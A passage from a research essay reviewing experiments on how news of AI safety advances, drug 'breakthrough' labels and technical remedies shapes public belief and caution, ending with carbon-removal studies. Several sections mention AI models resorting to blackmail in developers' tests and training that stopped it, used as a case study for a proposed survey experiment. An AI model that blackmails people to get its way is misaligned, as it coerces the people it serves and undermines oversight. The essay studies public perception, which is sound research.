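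According to the study's abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, which would be worrying if the same were true of safety claims, but the evidence in the paper is weaker than the abstract suggests. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies fell by 4.2 points on a 200-point scale, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual limit of 0.05. That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only chance results in the predicted direction; a two-sided test would give about 0.14. Of the two positive messages, only the journalist's produced a drop that passed the one-sided test (6 points, p = 0.034). People who read no message supported regulation fairly strongly, at 42 points above neutral, so even the larger drop left most of that support.

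### Experiments closer to a safety claim

Only one of these experiments asked about confidence in technical safety work. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms, such as by saying that models "think", affects readers' views. They gave most of their 815 American participants neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, in a humanising version and a plain one. The two versions had practically the same effect. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's substance may matter more than its style, but they tested only one kind of wording, and an exaggerated headline such as "found a fix" changes the substance as well as the style.

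To check that a text could change anyone's mind in one session, the researchers gave a fifth group of 97 people articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions such as how far testing an AI system can prevent people from using it for harmful purposes. Confidence in safety testing fell in this group, with a Bayes factor of 37, meaning that the answers were about 37 times more likely if confidence had changed than if it had not. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, so the change itself may have been small. The evidence on whether the group's views about humans losing control of AI had changed was inconclusive, which is surprising after they had read several pages on catastrophe.

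The questions about testing after the articles were different from the ones before. If the earlier questions were about whether testing can find mistakes and the later ones about whether it can stop criminals, for example, confidence would drop even among people who read nothing in between. The people who read neutral articles apparently answered the same questions in the same order, so comparing the two groups would solve this problem. Hou and colleagues instead tested whether the 97 people's answers differed from their own earlier ones. The data are public, so someone could still compare the two groups.

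A German experiment used news that does resemble a safety claim, though it was about factory robots. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026), 1,151 working-age Germans each read one of six short mock newspaper articles. One reported that assembly robots reduce accidents, with 30% fewer serious injuries, and its counterpart reported 30% more. The other four were about jobs and workers' autonomy.

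People found the positive articles far more reassuring than the negative ones, but their general opinions differed much less. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score for the risk of working with robots was 61.4 after a positive article and 55.8 after a negative one. The paper describes the lower number as the higher risk, which makes sense only if higher scores mean that people felt safer. If so, people felt 5.6 points safer after a positive article than after a negative one. Every group read an article, so the whole difference could come from the negative articles frightening people.

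The word "safeguards" can mean different things to different people. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults about AI systems that might be able to feel, and 85% of those who got the question agreed that developers should start implementing safeguards now. As the researchers point out, the question didn't specify the risks or who faced them. Some respondents may have wanted to protect people from the AI, and others to protect the AI from suffering. The question asked what developers should do, so it can't show whether people worry less when they hear that safeguards exist.

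### Arguments with and without a reply

A small test by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, suggests that a reply can matter more than the argument it answers. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published in September 2024, about 570 Americans in four rounds estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one argument that AI is dangerous, and then estimated the chance again.

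In the first round, where counterarguments appeared below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. If the text had been equally likely to move people in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur only about one time in 80. In the main round, which had 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

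Whether readers saw counterarguments depended on which round they took part in, not on random assignment, and the authors call the project "small and scrappy". One of the eleven texts was a dummy that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music, yet readers rated it the third most compelling argument for danger. Some were probably being polite or hadn't read it closely.

The argument from expert opinion, which quoted experts putting the chance of extinction at about 5%, did worst at raising people's estimates. A plausible explanation, suggested by a commenter on the post, is that 5% was good news to the typical participant, who had started at 11%. A warning can therefore reassure people who were expecting something worse, and by the same logic a report that researchers have fixed AI blackmail can alarm people who had never heard of the problem.

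### The Harvard event

At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The audience's median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

That 20-point jump in the median exaggerates how much people's views changed. The audience chose from seven ranges, and the researchers reported the midpoint of the range containing the median answer. That range went from 40–60% to 60–80%, so the reported median rose from 50% to 70%, although 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

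The audience was also unusual, because these people had chosen to attend a talk arguing that AI will kill everyone. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although the Harvard respondents were told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Only 89 of about 180 attendees completed both questionnaires, the study had no comparison group, and Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote the paper.

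The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and eight didn't change them. If reassurance works the same way, it would most affect people who know little about alignment, a group that includes nearly everyone.

### How large the effects are

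The studies use different scales, but dividing each change by the range of its scale allows a rough comparison. For example, a rise of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 0.28 out of a possible 4, or 7%.

| Experiment | Text | What people rated | Change as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Existential headlines | AI's capability to cause existential harm | 6–7% higher (five-point scale), 3% higher (ten-point scale) |
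| Long mock articles, May 2024 | Benefits of AI | Whether benefits outweigh risks | 4% towards benefits |
| Long mock articles, May 2024 | Risks of AI | Whether benefits outweigh risks | 11% towards risks |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI saves energy | AI's effect on the environment | 10% better |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI saves energy | AI's effect on humanity | 1% better (could be zero) |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI wastes energy | AI's effect on humanity | 5% worse |
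| Brauner and colleagues | Positive or negative robot article | Safety of working with robots | 6% between the two |
| AI Impacts | One argument for danger | Chance of catastrophe | About 1% higher |
| Kestin and Soares | An hour of talk and discussion | Chance of catastrophe | 6% higher |

By this measure, an hour with Soares shifted views about as much as five headlines did. The measure is crude, because a percentage point means more on a scale where most people give similar answers. But the largest shift from good news, 10%, came when the question was about exactly the information in the message people had just received. Good news had little or no detectable effect when the question was broader than the message.

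Bad news mostly changed people's views more than good news did, which suggests that reassuring people about AI is harder than frightening them. Extinction could be an exception. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk the least effective theme for mobilising them. The authors, who work for campaign and policy organisations, attribute this partly to a tendency to dismiss reminders of death. If they are right, people might be glad to accept a story that lets them stop thinking about extinction, but this is a guess, because the study didn't test such a story.

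### Why the effects may differ outside an experiment

People in experiments usually answer while the subject is still the main thing on their minds, and Hou and colleagues even excluded anyone who failed a reading test. Someone who only glances at the same article in daily life may forget it within hours. Participants can also often guess what the researchers are interested in, and some will give the answers they think the researchers want.

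None of these studies reports following up with participants. Other researchers used a chatbot to change people's attitudes, then measured those attitudes again over several months. Most of the changes remained after a week, but by the seventh week only the arguments told as stories still had an effect. The effect of a short news report about a technical result would probably fade sooner than that of a personal conversation, though repetition could make up for this. Someone who sees a new "breakthrough" every few months might gradually conclude that researchers have nearly solved the problem, and an experiment with one article wouldn't detect this.

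Competing messages should also shrink the effects. Outside an experiment, people see reports of safety advances alongside reports of incidents and warnings, and the AI Impacts test suggests that a reply can cancel or even reverse an argument's effect. Warnings about the messenger can also reduce persuasion. In a preregistered American experiment with 2,144 people in the winter of 2025–26, the strongest warning that chatbots may be biased made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive.

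That finding makes it likely that distrust of AI companies, which most Americans share, keeps some readers from believing the companies' safety claims. There is little direct evidence of this. Brodeur and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, but neither messenger worked for an AI company. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), an account of a consultancy's research, reports that people disbelieved many of the "miraculous claims" in a script promoting AI. It also calls the script's arguments weak, so perhaps people would have believed better ones.

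### The missing experiment

An experiment on news of an alignment advance would be fairly easy to run. It should use a real result, such as the end of blackmail in Anthropic's tests, and divide people at random into five groups:

| Group | What they read |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | An article about the restoration of a railway bridge |
| Problem | An article reporting that AI models resorted to blackmail in tests |
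| Fix | The same article, adding that new training has stopped the blackmail |
| Fix with limits | The Fix article, adding that the tests used invented situations and alignment remains unsolved |
| Fix with a critic | The Fix article, followed by an outside expert who doubts that the result matters much |

The main comparison is between Fix and Problem, because those articles are identical except for the safety claim. Comparing Fix only with Unrelated would mix the effect of the reassurance with the shock of learning that AI models ever blackmailed anyone. That comparison is still useful because it shows the story's overall effect on people who hadn't heard about the problem. They could easily finish the Fix article more worried than if they had read about the bridge.

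To test distrust, half of the people in the three Fix groups would read that a company achieved the result, and the other half would read that university researchers did. Both versions should be true, so the result should ideally come from a company and a university working together, even if that means replacing the blackmail example.

#### What to ask

The experiment needs a separate question for each of the four meanings of "solved":

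1. **The named failure.** Do the newest AI models still resort to blackmail in their developers' tests?
2. **The general problem.** Do researchers know how to make any AI system do what people intend, including future systems more capable than people? The multiple-choice question proposed for pollsters above would work here.
3. **Control in practice.** How confident are you that somebody, such as a company or a government, has the risks of advanced AI under control?
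4. **The remaining risk.** What is the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century?

Every question except the last should offer "I don't know" on screen. The last should ask people to type a number and let them skip it. Everyone has to answer in the same format, because AI Impacts found that people gave noticeably lower probabilities when they chose from buttons than when they typed or used a slider.

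Readers of the Fix article should change their answer to the first question, because the article gives the answer. A change in their answer to the second would be the clearest sign of overconfidence, since the article reports a fix for only one failure. The third and fourth are harder to judge, because a reader could reasonably become a little more confident that a company is paying attention, or slightly lower a very high estimate of the risk. For those two questions, the size of any change matters more than whether one occurs.

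#### How many people it needs

The sample should be large enough for the second question. Suppose that 10% of the Problem group say researchers can already align any AI system, and that the Fix article raises this to 13%. With four questions, there are four chances of a false alarm, so each test should use a significance level of 1.25% instead of 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of people in each group is:

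> n = (2.50 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²
>
> n = 11.15 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) / 0.03² ≈ 2,500

The 2.50 comes from the stricter significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Five groups of 2,500 make 12,500 people, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three studies. The 7,500 people in the three Fix groups would also be enough to detect a difference of about two points between the company and university versions at the ordinary 5% level.

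The 10% is a guess. If the true figure is 20%, detecting a rise of three points would take about 4,200 people in each group. A pilot survey of a few hundred people would estimate the figure well enough to set the sample size.

The researchers should ask everyone the same questions again a month later, and only then explain the purpose of the study and the limits of the result. If 70% of people came back, each group would have 1,750 left. The study would then have only about a 60% chance of detecting a three-point effect, even if the effect hadn't faded. A study meant mainly to measure lasting effects should therefore start with more people or fewer groups. The critic group would be easiest to drop.

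## Experiments on how "breakthrough" claims in science and medicine change belief

News of a breakthrough can make readers overconfident in two ways. They may think the result is better than it is, for instance that a cancer drug saves lives when researchers have only seen it shrink tumours. They may also think they understand the subject better than they do, and so see no need to ask an expert. After reading a single article about an AI model that stopped cheating, a reader might conclude that researchers have solved alignment, and might also feel able to judge whether they have. Medical researchers and psychologists have run experiments on both kinds of overconfidence in other fields.

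### One word in a drug announcement

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can label a drug a "breakthrough" therapy on preliminary evidence that it may be a substantial improvement on existing treatments. This is a much lower standard than the everyday meaning of the word suggests.

Krishnamurti and colleagues (2015), in *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language*, recruited 597 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each read a short news excerpt about "Zykanta", an invented name for a drug based on a real lung cancer treatment that the FDA had approved because it shrank tumours. The excerpt came in five versions, all with the same facts about risks and benefits:

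- The facts alone, including that the drug met the criteria for the label, but without the word "breakthrough".
- The facts, with the drug called "promising".
- The facts, with the drug called a "breakthrough".
- The "breakthrough" version, plus a warning that continued approval "may be" contingent on further trials.
- The same warning, with "is" instead of "may be".

AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* (2015) reports that 11% of the people who read only the facts thought the drug was very or completely effective. With either "promising" or "breakthrough" added, the share was between 23% and 25%. The share who called the evidence strong or extremely strong rose from 43% to 59% with "promising" and to 63% with "breakthrough". The warnings reduced how many people wrongly believed that the drug had been proven to save lives.

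With about 120 people per version, the margin of error is nearly 10 points, so the true rise in the share who thought the drug highly effective could be as small as 3 points or larger than 20. The study was also far too small to distinguish the effect of "promising" from that of "breakthrough", so a company that avoids "breakthrough" may mislead people just as much with "promising". The FDA used "breakthrough" in all its announcements approving such drugs and "promising" in almost half.

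A single word therefore roughly doubled the share of people who thought the drug highly effective. It gave them no good reason to think so, because everyone had already read that the drug met the criteria. Outside the experiment, too, the label is weak evidence that a drug works better. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites one comparison of 58 drugs that found no significant advantage for those with the label, and another of 52 cancer drugs that found an advantage on only two of four measures of benefit.

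Krishnamurti and colleagues also asked people to choose between two newly approved drugs for a potentially deadly condition, and 92% chose the "breakthrough" drug. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *FDA "Breakthrough Drugs"* gives the full wording, which said the other drug had "not been shown to improve survival or disease-related symptoms" and included no such statement about the "breakthrough" drug. People could sensibly have preferred the "breakthrough" drug for that reason, so the 92% doesn't measure the effect of the word alone. The choice looks irrational in AJMC's account, which describes the other option as a drug that met the breakthrough criteria.

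Doctors misunderstand the label too. *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards* (Deak, 2016) describes a survey of American internists and specialists. The 692 who replied, 60% of those contacted, had major gaps in their knowledge of both the label and the FDA's standards for approving drugs. In an editorial published with the Zykanta study and quoted by Reuters (2015), Joseph Ross and Rita Redberg urged Congress and the FDA to stop using words like "breakthrough."

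### Health news with and without spin

Most announcements exaggerate with more than one word. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, tested real news stories about drugs. They looked for studies that had attracted a lot of attention and picked the story with the most spin about each one, until they had 30 stories. They then rewrote every story without the spin, changing all the headlines and, in 18 stories, cutting or altering interviews with researchers or other experts.

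Their 900 participants came from Inspire, an American online community for patients and caregivers. Each read one story, either the original or the rewritten version, with the names of the drug, the news outlet and any funder removed. They then rated how probable it was that the treatment would benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). Boutron and colleagues ran a separate trial, with 300 people, for each type of research:

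| Research in the story | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial in patients, without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These differences are 17% to 23% of the scale, about twice the largest effect of good news in the AI experiments described earlier. They are probably close to the largest that spin can produce, because the researchers chose the most exaggerated stories they could find. The researchers also added cautions to all the rewritten stories. The standard caution for animal and laboratory studies was that less than 1% of drugs tested at that stage are approved for patients. The trials therefore can't separate the effect of removing the spin from the effect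 of adding a caution.

Readers rated treatments tested on animals or cells about as highly as those tested in randomised trials on patients, and slightly higher when the stories had no spin. The three trials used different stories, so the comparison is rough, but it is discouraging for AI, where a journalist may mention that the researchers used a small model and trust readers to make allowances. Even without spin, the animal and laboratory studies scored 5.8 out of 10, which seems very high next to an approval rate below 1%. Some people may have used the scale to show a generally favourable view instead of estimating a probability.

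Spin sways experts too, though less easily. In a 2014 trial, cancer researchers read summaries of clinical trials with or without spin, and those who read the spun summaries rated the treatments 0.71 points more beneficial, according to *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*. Boutron and colleagues suggest the effect was smaller because the researchers had more experience, and because a scientific summary contains less spin and more data than a news story.

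The 2019 participants weren't typical of the public. Boutron and colleagues sent 80,763 invitations to get their 900 readers, most of whom were women over 50. They also didn't measure whether the stories changed anyone's behavior. They do describe a real case in which people with the nerve disease ALS quickly began taking lithium after a study in animals and a small number of patients suggested it could slow the disease. Later research found that it didn't work.

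### Where the exaggeration starts

Some of the spin in news stories is already in the material that journalists receive. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 news stories about them. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

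| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| A stronger claim about cause, from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Applying animal or laboratory results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, the odds that a news story did too were 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3. When the release didn't exaggerate, they were 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22. Dividing 4.3 by 0.22 gives an odds ratio of about 20. Exaggeration in the news was only about four and a half times as common when the release exaggerated (81% versus 18%), not 20 times.

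Sumner and colleagues say this association doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Suppose a paper reports that people who eat more chocolate have better memories. A press officer may write that chocolate improves memory, and a journalist who has read only the paper may write the same thing, because the finding is easy to read as causal. The two texts would then match even though neither influenced the other. A proper test would be to send journalists randomly assigned versions of the same press release, which researchers have since tried.

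The press releases probably still caused much of the exaggeration in the news, because journalists rely on them heavily for science stories. If so, much of the responsibility lies with the scientists, who usually help to write the releases and approve them. Exaggerating may not have won more coverage. Journalists covered 57% of the releases that exaggerated a claim about cause and 50% of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

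Spin can start in a paper's abstract, before the press release is written. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) followed 41 clinical trials from the paper to the news. Of the 17 trials whose abstracts contained spin, 16 had the same spin in the press release and the news. Only three of the other 24 had spin in the press release. The word "reliably" in the title of the Anthropic fellows' study could spread in the same way.

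### Borrowed understanding

People can also feel more knowledgeable after reading that an expert understands something, even if they have learned nothing about it. Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, tested this with invented discoveries, such as a rock that glows without a light source and a weather system that rains helium. In four online experiments, nearly 700 volunteers read brief descriptions that didn't explain how the phenomena worked. Some said scientists understood the phenomenon, and others said scientists didn't yet understand it. Volunteers then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

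Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) gives people's average ratings of their own understanding in three of the experiments. In the first, with 69 people, the average was 2.42 when scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when they didn't. In the second, with 106 people, the averages were 1.93 and 1.63. In the fourth, 257 people read shorter descriptions and a reminder that a description is not an explanation, and the averages were 2.10 and 1.90. Hardly anybody felt they understood helium rain, but people consistently felt they understood it slightly better when scientists did.

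The second experiment also included phenomena that scientists understood but whose explanations the government kept secret. The average rating for these was 1.77, and Sloman and Rabb conclude that the effect disappears when people can't access the explanation. The third experiment tested whether people were just giving the answer they thought was expected. Sloman and Rabb reasoned that people would feel less pressure to claim they understood something if they had been told it was hard, but the effect was the same for phenomena described as hard and as easy.

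The original experiments had no group that read nothing about what scientists knew, so the gap could mean either that good news raises people's sense of understanding or that bad news lowers it. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan (2020), in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, added this comparison in a study of Chinese students, which also included invented economic phenomena. The average rating was 2.88 when experts understood the phenomenon, 2.78 when the text didn't mention whether they did, and 2.60 when they didn't understand it. Only the drop from 2.78 to 2.60 was statistically significant. People seem to start with a faint sense of understanding and lose some of it when they learn that experts don't understand the phenomenon either, though the study couldn't rule out a small boost from good news.

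The Chinese study was only a partly successful replication. The overall effect was significant, but the effect for the scientific phenomena alone narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06). Nearly all of that smaller effect came from the glowing rock. For helium rain the effect was reversed, and people felt they understood it better when scientists didn't. Fullerton and colleagues also dropped about a third of the 322 participants from the main analysis, and participants answered faster than the researchers had hoped.

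The effect may also extend to politics. *How others drive our sense of understanding of policies* (Rabb, Han and Sloman, 2020) reports five experiments on contested issues such as climate change. According to Fullerton and colleagues, learning that experts understood a policy affected American liberals and conservatives equally.

Some philosophers think this isn't much of an error. *Scaffolding informed consent* argues that people who say they know how a flush toilet works are in a sense right, because they can get the knowledge from a plumber. They are wrong only in thinking that they have it themselves. On this view, someone who feels better informed after reading that researchers can now explain an AI model's behaviour is partly reporting that somebody is handling the problem. This is close to perceived control, and whether it is justified depends on whether the researchers really can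 explain the behaviour.

### When an article is easy to read

People can borrow a sense of understanding from others without hearing any explanation, but a simple explanation can also make them overconfident. In *When science becomes too easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) asked 73 Germans to imagine that a friend had a health question, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each participant answered four such questions, reading a real article on each one first. Two of the articles were written for medical professionals, and two came from popular outlets such as the tabloid Bild.

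*Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) reports that people found both kinds of article credible. But after reading the popular articles, they agreed more with the claim, felt more confident that they understood the issue and were less likely to think they needed to consult an expert. Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* criticised the study for its small sample.

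Another problem is that the tabloid articles may have exaggerated more than the professional ones, in which case people were responding partly to spin. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) describes a 2012 experiment that gives better evidence that ease itself matters. Both versions made the same arguments, and the easier one only translated the technical terms into everyday words. It again made people more inclined to agree, surer of their judgement and less keen to consult an expert.

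Later work has mostly found the same thing. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 people animated videos that summarised scientific studies in either plain or scientific language. Viewers found the plain videos more credible and felt more confident that they could evaluate the research after watching them. Some people first watched a video designed to counteract this bias, but it made no difference. The choice of language also didn't affect how likely people were to say they would look for more information or share the study on social media, so the extra confidence may not change what people do.

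But Salzmann and colleagues also cite experiments in which references and details of the methods made a text more credible, the opposite of what this research would predict. The 2021 study found that an easy text was more persuasive than a difficult one only when it agreed with what readers already believed. Its participants were 43 German students who were convinced that humans are the main cause of climate change. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

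### How far the results carry over to AI

AI announcements differ from these experiments in several ways, and some of the differences should make overconfidence worse while others should reduce it.

**AI alignment has no agreed measure of success.** Doctors can count how many patients are alive after five years, but nobody has an equivalent measure of whether an AI system is aligned. Even in medicine, regulators often accept a surrogate instead, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for the benefit patients want. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that only 21.7% of a set of breakthrough approvals rested on main trials that measured a clinical outcome as their primary result. A perfect score on a blackmail test is also a surrogate. Later trials can show whether patients whose tumours shrank also lived longer, but no test yet shows whether a model that passes today's evaluations would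 stay safe if it became much more capable.

News of AI safety advances should make readers more overconfident about the general problem than medical news does. Someone who reads that a drug hasn't been shown to prolong life knows exactly what is missing, but it is much harder to picture what is missing when "alignment remains unsolved". Journalists also have no equivalent of the warning that less than 1% of drugs tested on animals reach patients, because nobody can count how many alignment methods have ultimately succeeded. The difference should be much smaller for beliefs about a specific failure such as blackmail, since researchers can count blackmail attempts as easily as they can measure tumours.

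**No regulator endorses AI "breakthroughs."** Everyone in the Zykanta experiment read that the FDA had approved the drug, and in medicine "breakthrough" is an official label as well as a word of praise. Each use of the word by an AI company or headline writer should therefore impress readers less, but a company can use it as often as it likes. A regulator can also order follow-up studies that expose a disappointing drug, although Eglovitch (2024), in *Breakthrough therapies approved based on surrogate endpoints often lack postmarketing requirements*, reports that the FDA often doesn't require them. Without a regulator, any overconfidence an AI announcement creates may last longer.

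**The company announcing an advance often sells the product.** This should make readers more sceptical, at least when they notice it. Boutron and colleagues replaced funders' names with generic wording, so participants could at most see whether a for-profit organisation had paid for the research, not which one. Readers of an AI company's announcement know which company it is, and most Americans distrust the people who run such companies. Sloman advises people to rely on scientists without financial conflicts rather than on industry groups.

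That protection is incomplete. The headline on Goodfire's probes credited "scientists", so people who read only the headline had no reason to discount it as a company's claim. In experiments that the 2021 study summarises, easy texts kept their advantage even when the source was obviously not credible. Sellers also have more reason to exaggerate. More than a third of British university press releases contained exaggerated advice, even though the universities were mostly competing for attention rather than selling a product. Readers may therefore discount a company's claims and still end up overconfident, because those claims were more exaggerated to begin with.

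**Companies keep some of the work secret.** If Sloman and Rabb's second experiment applies here, people shouldn't feel that they understand a result much better when a laboratory announces it but won't explain it. Secrecy wouldn't reduce the effect much in the cases described earlier, since Anthropic and Goodfire both wrote papers about their methods. People in the experiments didn't need to see an explanation as long as they thought one was available.

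**Many readers are already worried about AI.** A reassuring article contradicts what they believe, so by the logic of the 2021 study, simple language shouldn't make it more convincing to them. Simple language should add most to the article's persuasiveness among people who already think AI is under control, such as those who told Eom and colleagues that AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do. This effect might barely show up in a poll, because these people would mostly become surer of an answer they had already given.

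**Journalists keep reporting that nobody understands AI**, as TIME did in its 2024 article on Claude's features. If the Chinese results are right, such statements lower people's sense that they understand the subject, and news that researchers can now look inside a model would give them less reason for that humility. The effect on people's sense of their own understanding could therefore be larger for AI than for a glowing rock, which nobody had heard of before the experiment.

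## Whether news of a technical remedy makes people less careful

Too much faith in a remedy does the most harm when it makes people less careful. This effect is called moral hazard, a term from insurance. For example, a driver might park on a worse street because the insurer will pay if someone steals the car. Climate researchers borrowed the term for the fear that talk of technical remedies will weaken the will to cut emissions. Merk and Wagner (2024), in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, call this use a misnomer and suggest "risk compensation" or "lack of self-control" instead.

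News of a remedy can also make people more careful. Someone who learns that scientists are considering spraying sulphuric acid into the upper atmosphere may conclude that the climate is in serious trouble. Researchers call this effect a "clarion call". A report that an AI no longer blackmails people could make readers either more or less careful.

Taking less care isn't always a mistake, because a remedy that works makes each risky act less dangerous:

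> Expected harm = number of exposures × chance of harm in each one

Suppose a company's AI agent leaks confidential data in one task out of 1,000, and a fix reduces this to one in 4,000. The company can then give the agent four times as many tasks before it has more leaks than before the fix. In general, if a remedy removes a fraction r of the risk, exposure can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r) before people are worse off. If people have heard about the remedy but don't have it, r is still zero, and all the extra exposure adds to the harm.

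### News of a coming vaccine

COVID-19 vaccines were in that position in December 2020. Andersson, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipation of COVID-19 vaccines reduces willingness to socially distance*, surveyed 1,617 Swedes between 10 and 13 December, as Britain was giving its first doses. Sweden had fewer compulsory restrictions than many countries, so much of the distancing there was voluntary.

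Half of the participants read a text about the vaccines before answering questions about ten intentions, such as keeping two metres from other people and isolating when ill. The other half read it after answering. The text said that some vaccines were more than 90% effective, that vaccination had begun in some countries, and that the European Union would probably approve the first vaccine by the end of the month.

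Those who read the text first gave less careful answers on all ten. Their combined index was 0.18 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). The largest drop, 0.26 standard deviations, was for avoiding social contact. A typical person who had read about the vaccines was roughly as willing to avoid social contact as someone at the 40th percentile of those who hadn't. People who had read the text were also 4 percentage points less likely to say they would join a hypothetical government programme that asked them to stay at home.

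Andersson and colleagues think the cause was optimism. The text made people agree more strongly, by 0.15 standard deviations, that life would be largely back to normal by February 2021. But it had no statistically significant effect on their estimates of how many months the restrictions would last.

As a vaccine approached, people became less willing to be cautious, even though caution had become more valuable. A forward-looking person should have become more careful, because skipping a party may only postpone an infection if no vaccine is coming, but could prevent it altogether if one is two months away.

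The study measured only intentions, minutes after people had read the text. The working paper was titled *Anticipation of COVID-19 Vaccines Reduces Social Distancing*, but the journal version more accurately refers to "willingness". The design also has a small flaw. After reading the vaccine text, the first group answered two questions about when the pandemic would end, then the questions about behaviour. The others hadn't seen those two questions when they answered the ones about behaviour. Some of the effect could therefore come from thinking about the end of the pandemic, regardless of vaccines. And since vaccines were in the headlines that month, the text may have worked more as a reminder than as news.

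### Good news about carbon emissions

Most AI safety announcements report progress rather than promise a cure, so messages about progress on climate change may be a closer parallel than messages about vaccines. In 2014 global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years, but they were still about as high as they had ever been.

Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing emissions. People who read the optimistic message felt less at risk from climate change, less distressed about it and less motivated to help reduce emissions than those who read the pessimistic one. Hornsey and Fielding did not find that the optimistic message made people feel more able to succeed in their efforts, which is the benefit advocates of hopeful messages expect.

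The paper's full title claims that focusing on progress "weakens mitigation motivation", which suggests that it left people less motivated than if they had read nothing. The abstract supports a weaker claim, that the optimistic message was "less successful in increasing" motivation than the pessimistic one. Bad news may simply have motivated people more than good news did, much as the negative AI articles described earlier mostly had larger effects than the positive ones.

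An earlier survey of 574 people by Hornsey and Fielding gives a reason to expect this, because it found that motivation to reduce emissions was strongly related to negative emotions about climate change and only weakly related to hope. In three other experiments, climate texts with a pessimistic ending also did better than those with an optimistic one.

At least one experiment had the opposite result. In *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior*, MacKinnon, Davis and Arnocky gave 140 North American adults invented environmental news articles that were either optimistic or pessimistic. The optimistic articles led to more environmentally friendly behaviour. The researchers observed this behaviour directly instead of relying on what people said they would do, which is an advantage over the other studies. But an experiment with two groups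 of about 70 people can reliably detect only a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. I expect any true effect on behaviour to be smaller than that, so the result needs repeating in a larger sample.

### Removing carbon and dimming the sun

Climate researchers have tested moral hazard most thoroughly on two proposed remedies, carbon removal and solar geoengineering. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, for example with machines or new forests. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The most common proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. People could easily mistake either remedy for a substitute for cutting emissions.

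In a 2017 study, Victoria Campbell-Arvai, Kim Wolske and two colleagues gave 984 American adults information about different forms of carbon removal. Learning about some of these, though not reforestation, made climate change seem less threatening, which in turn reduced support for cutting emissions.

An indirect effect has two steps, and it can exist even if overall support doesn't fall:

> Total effect = (change in perceived threat × effect of threat on support) + all other effects

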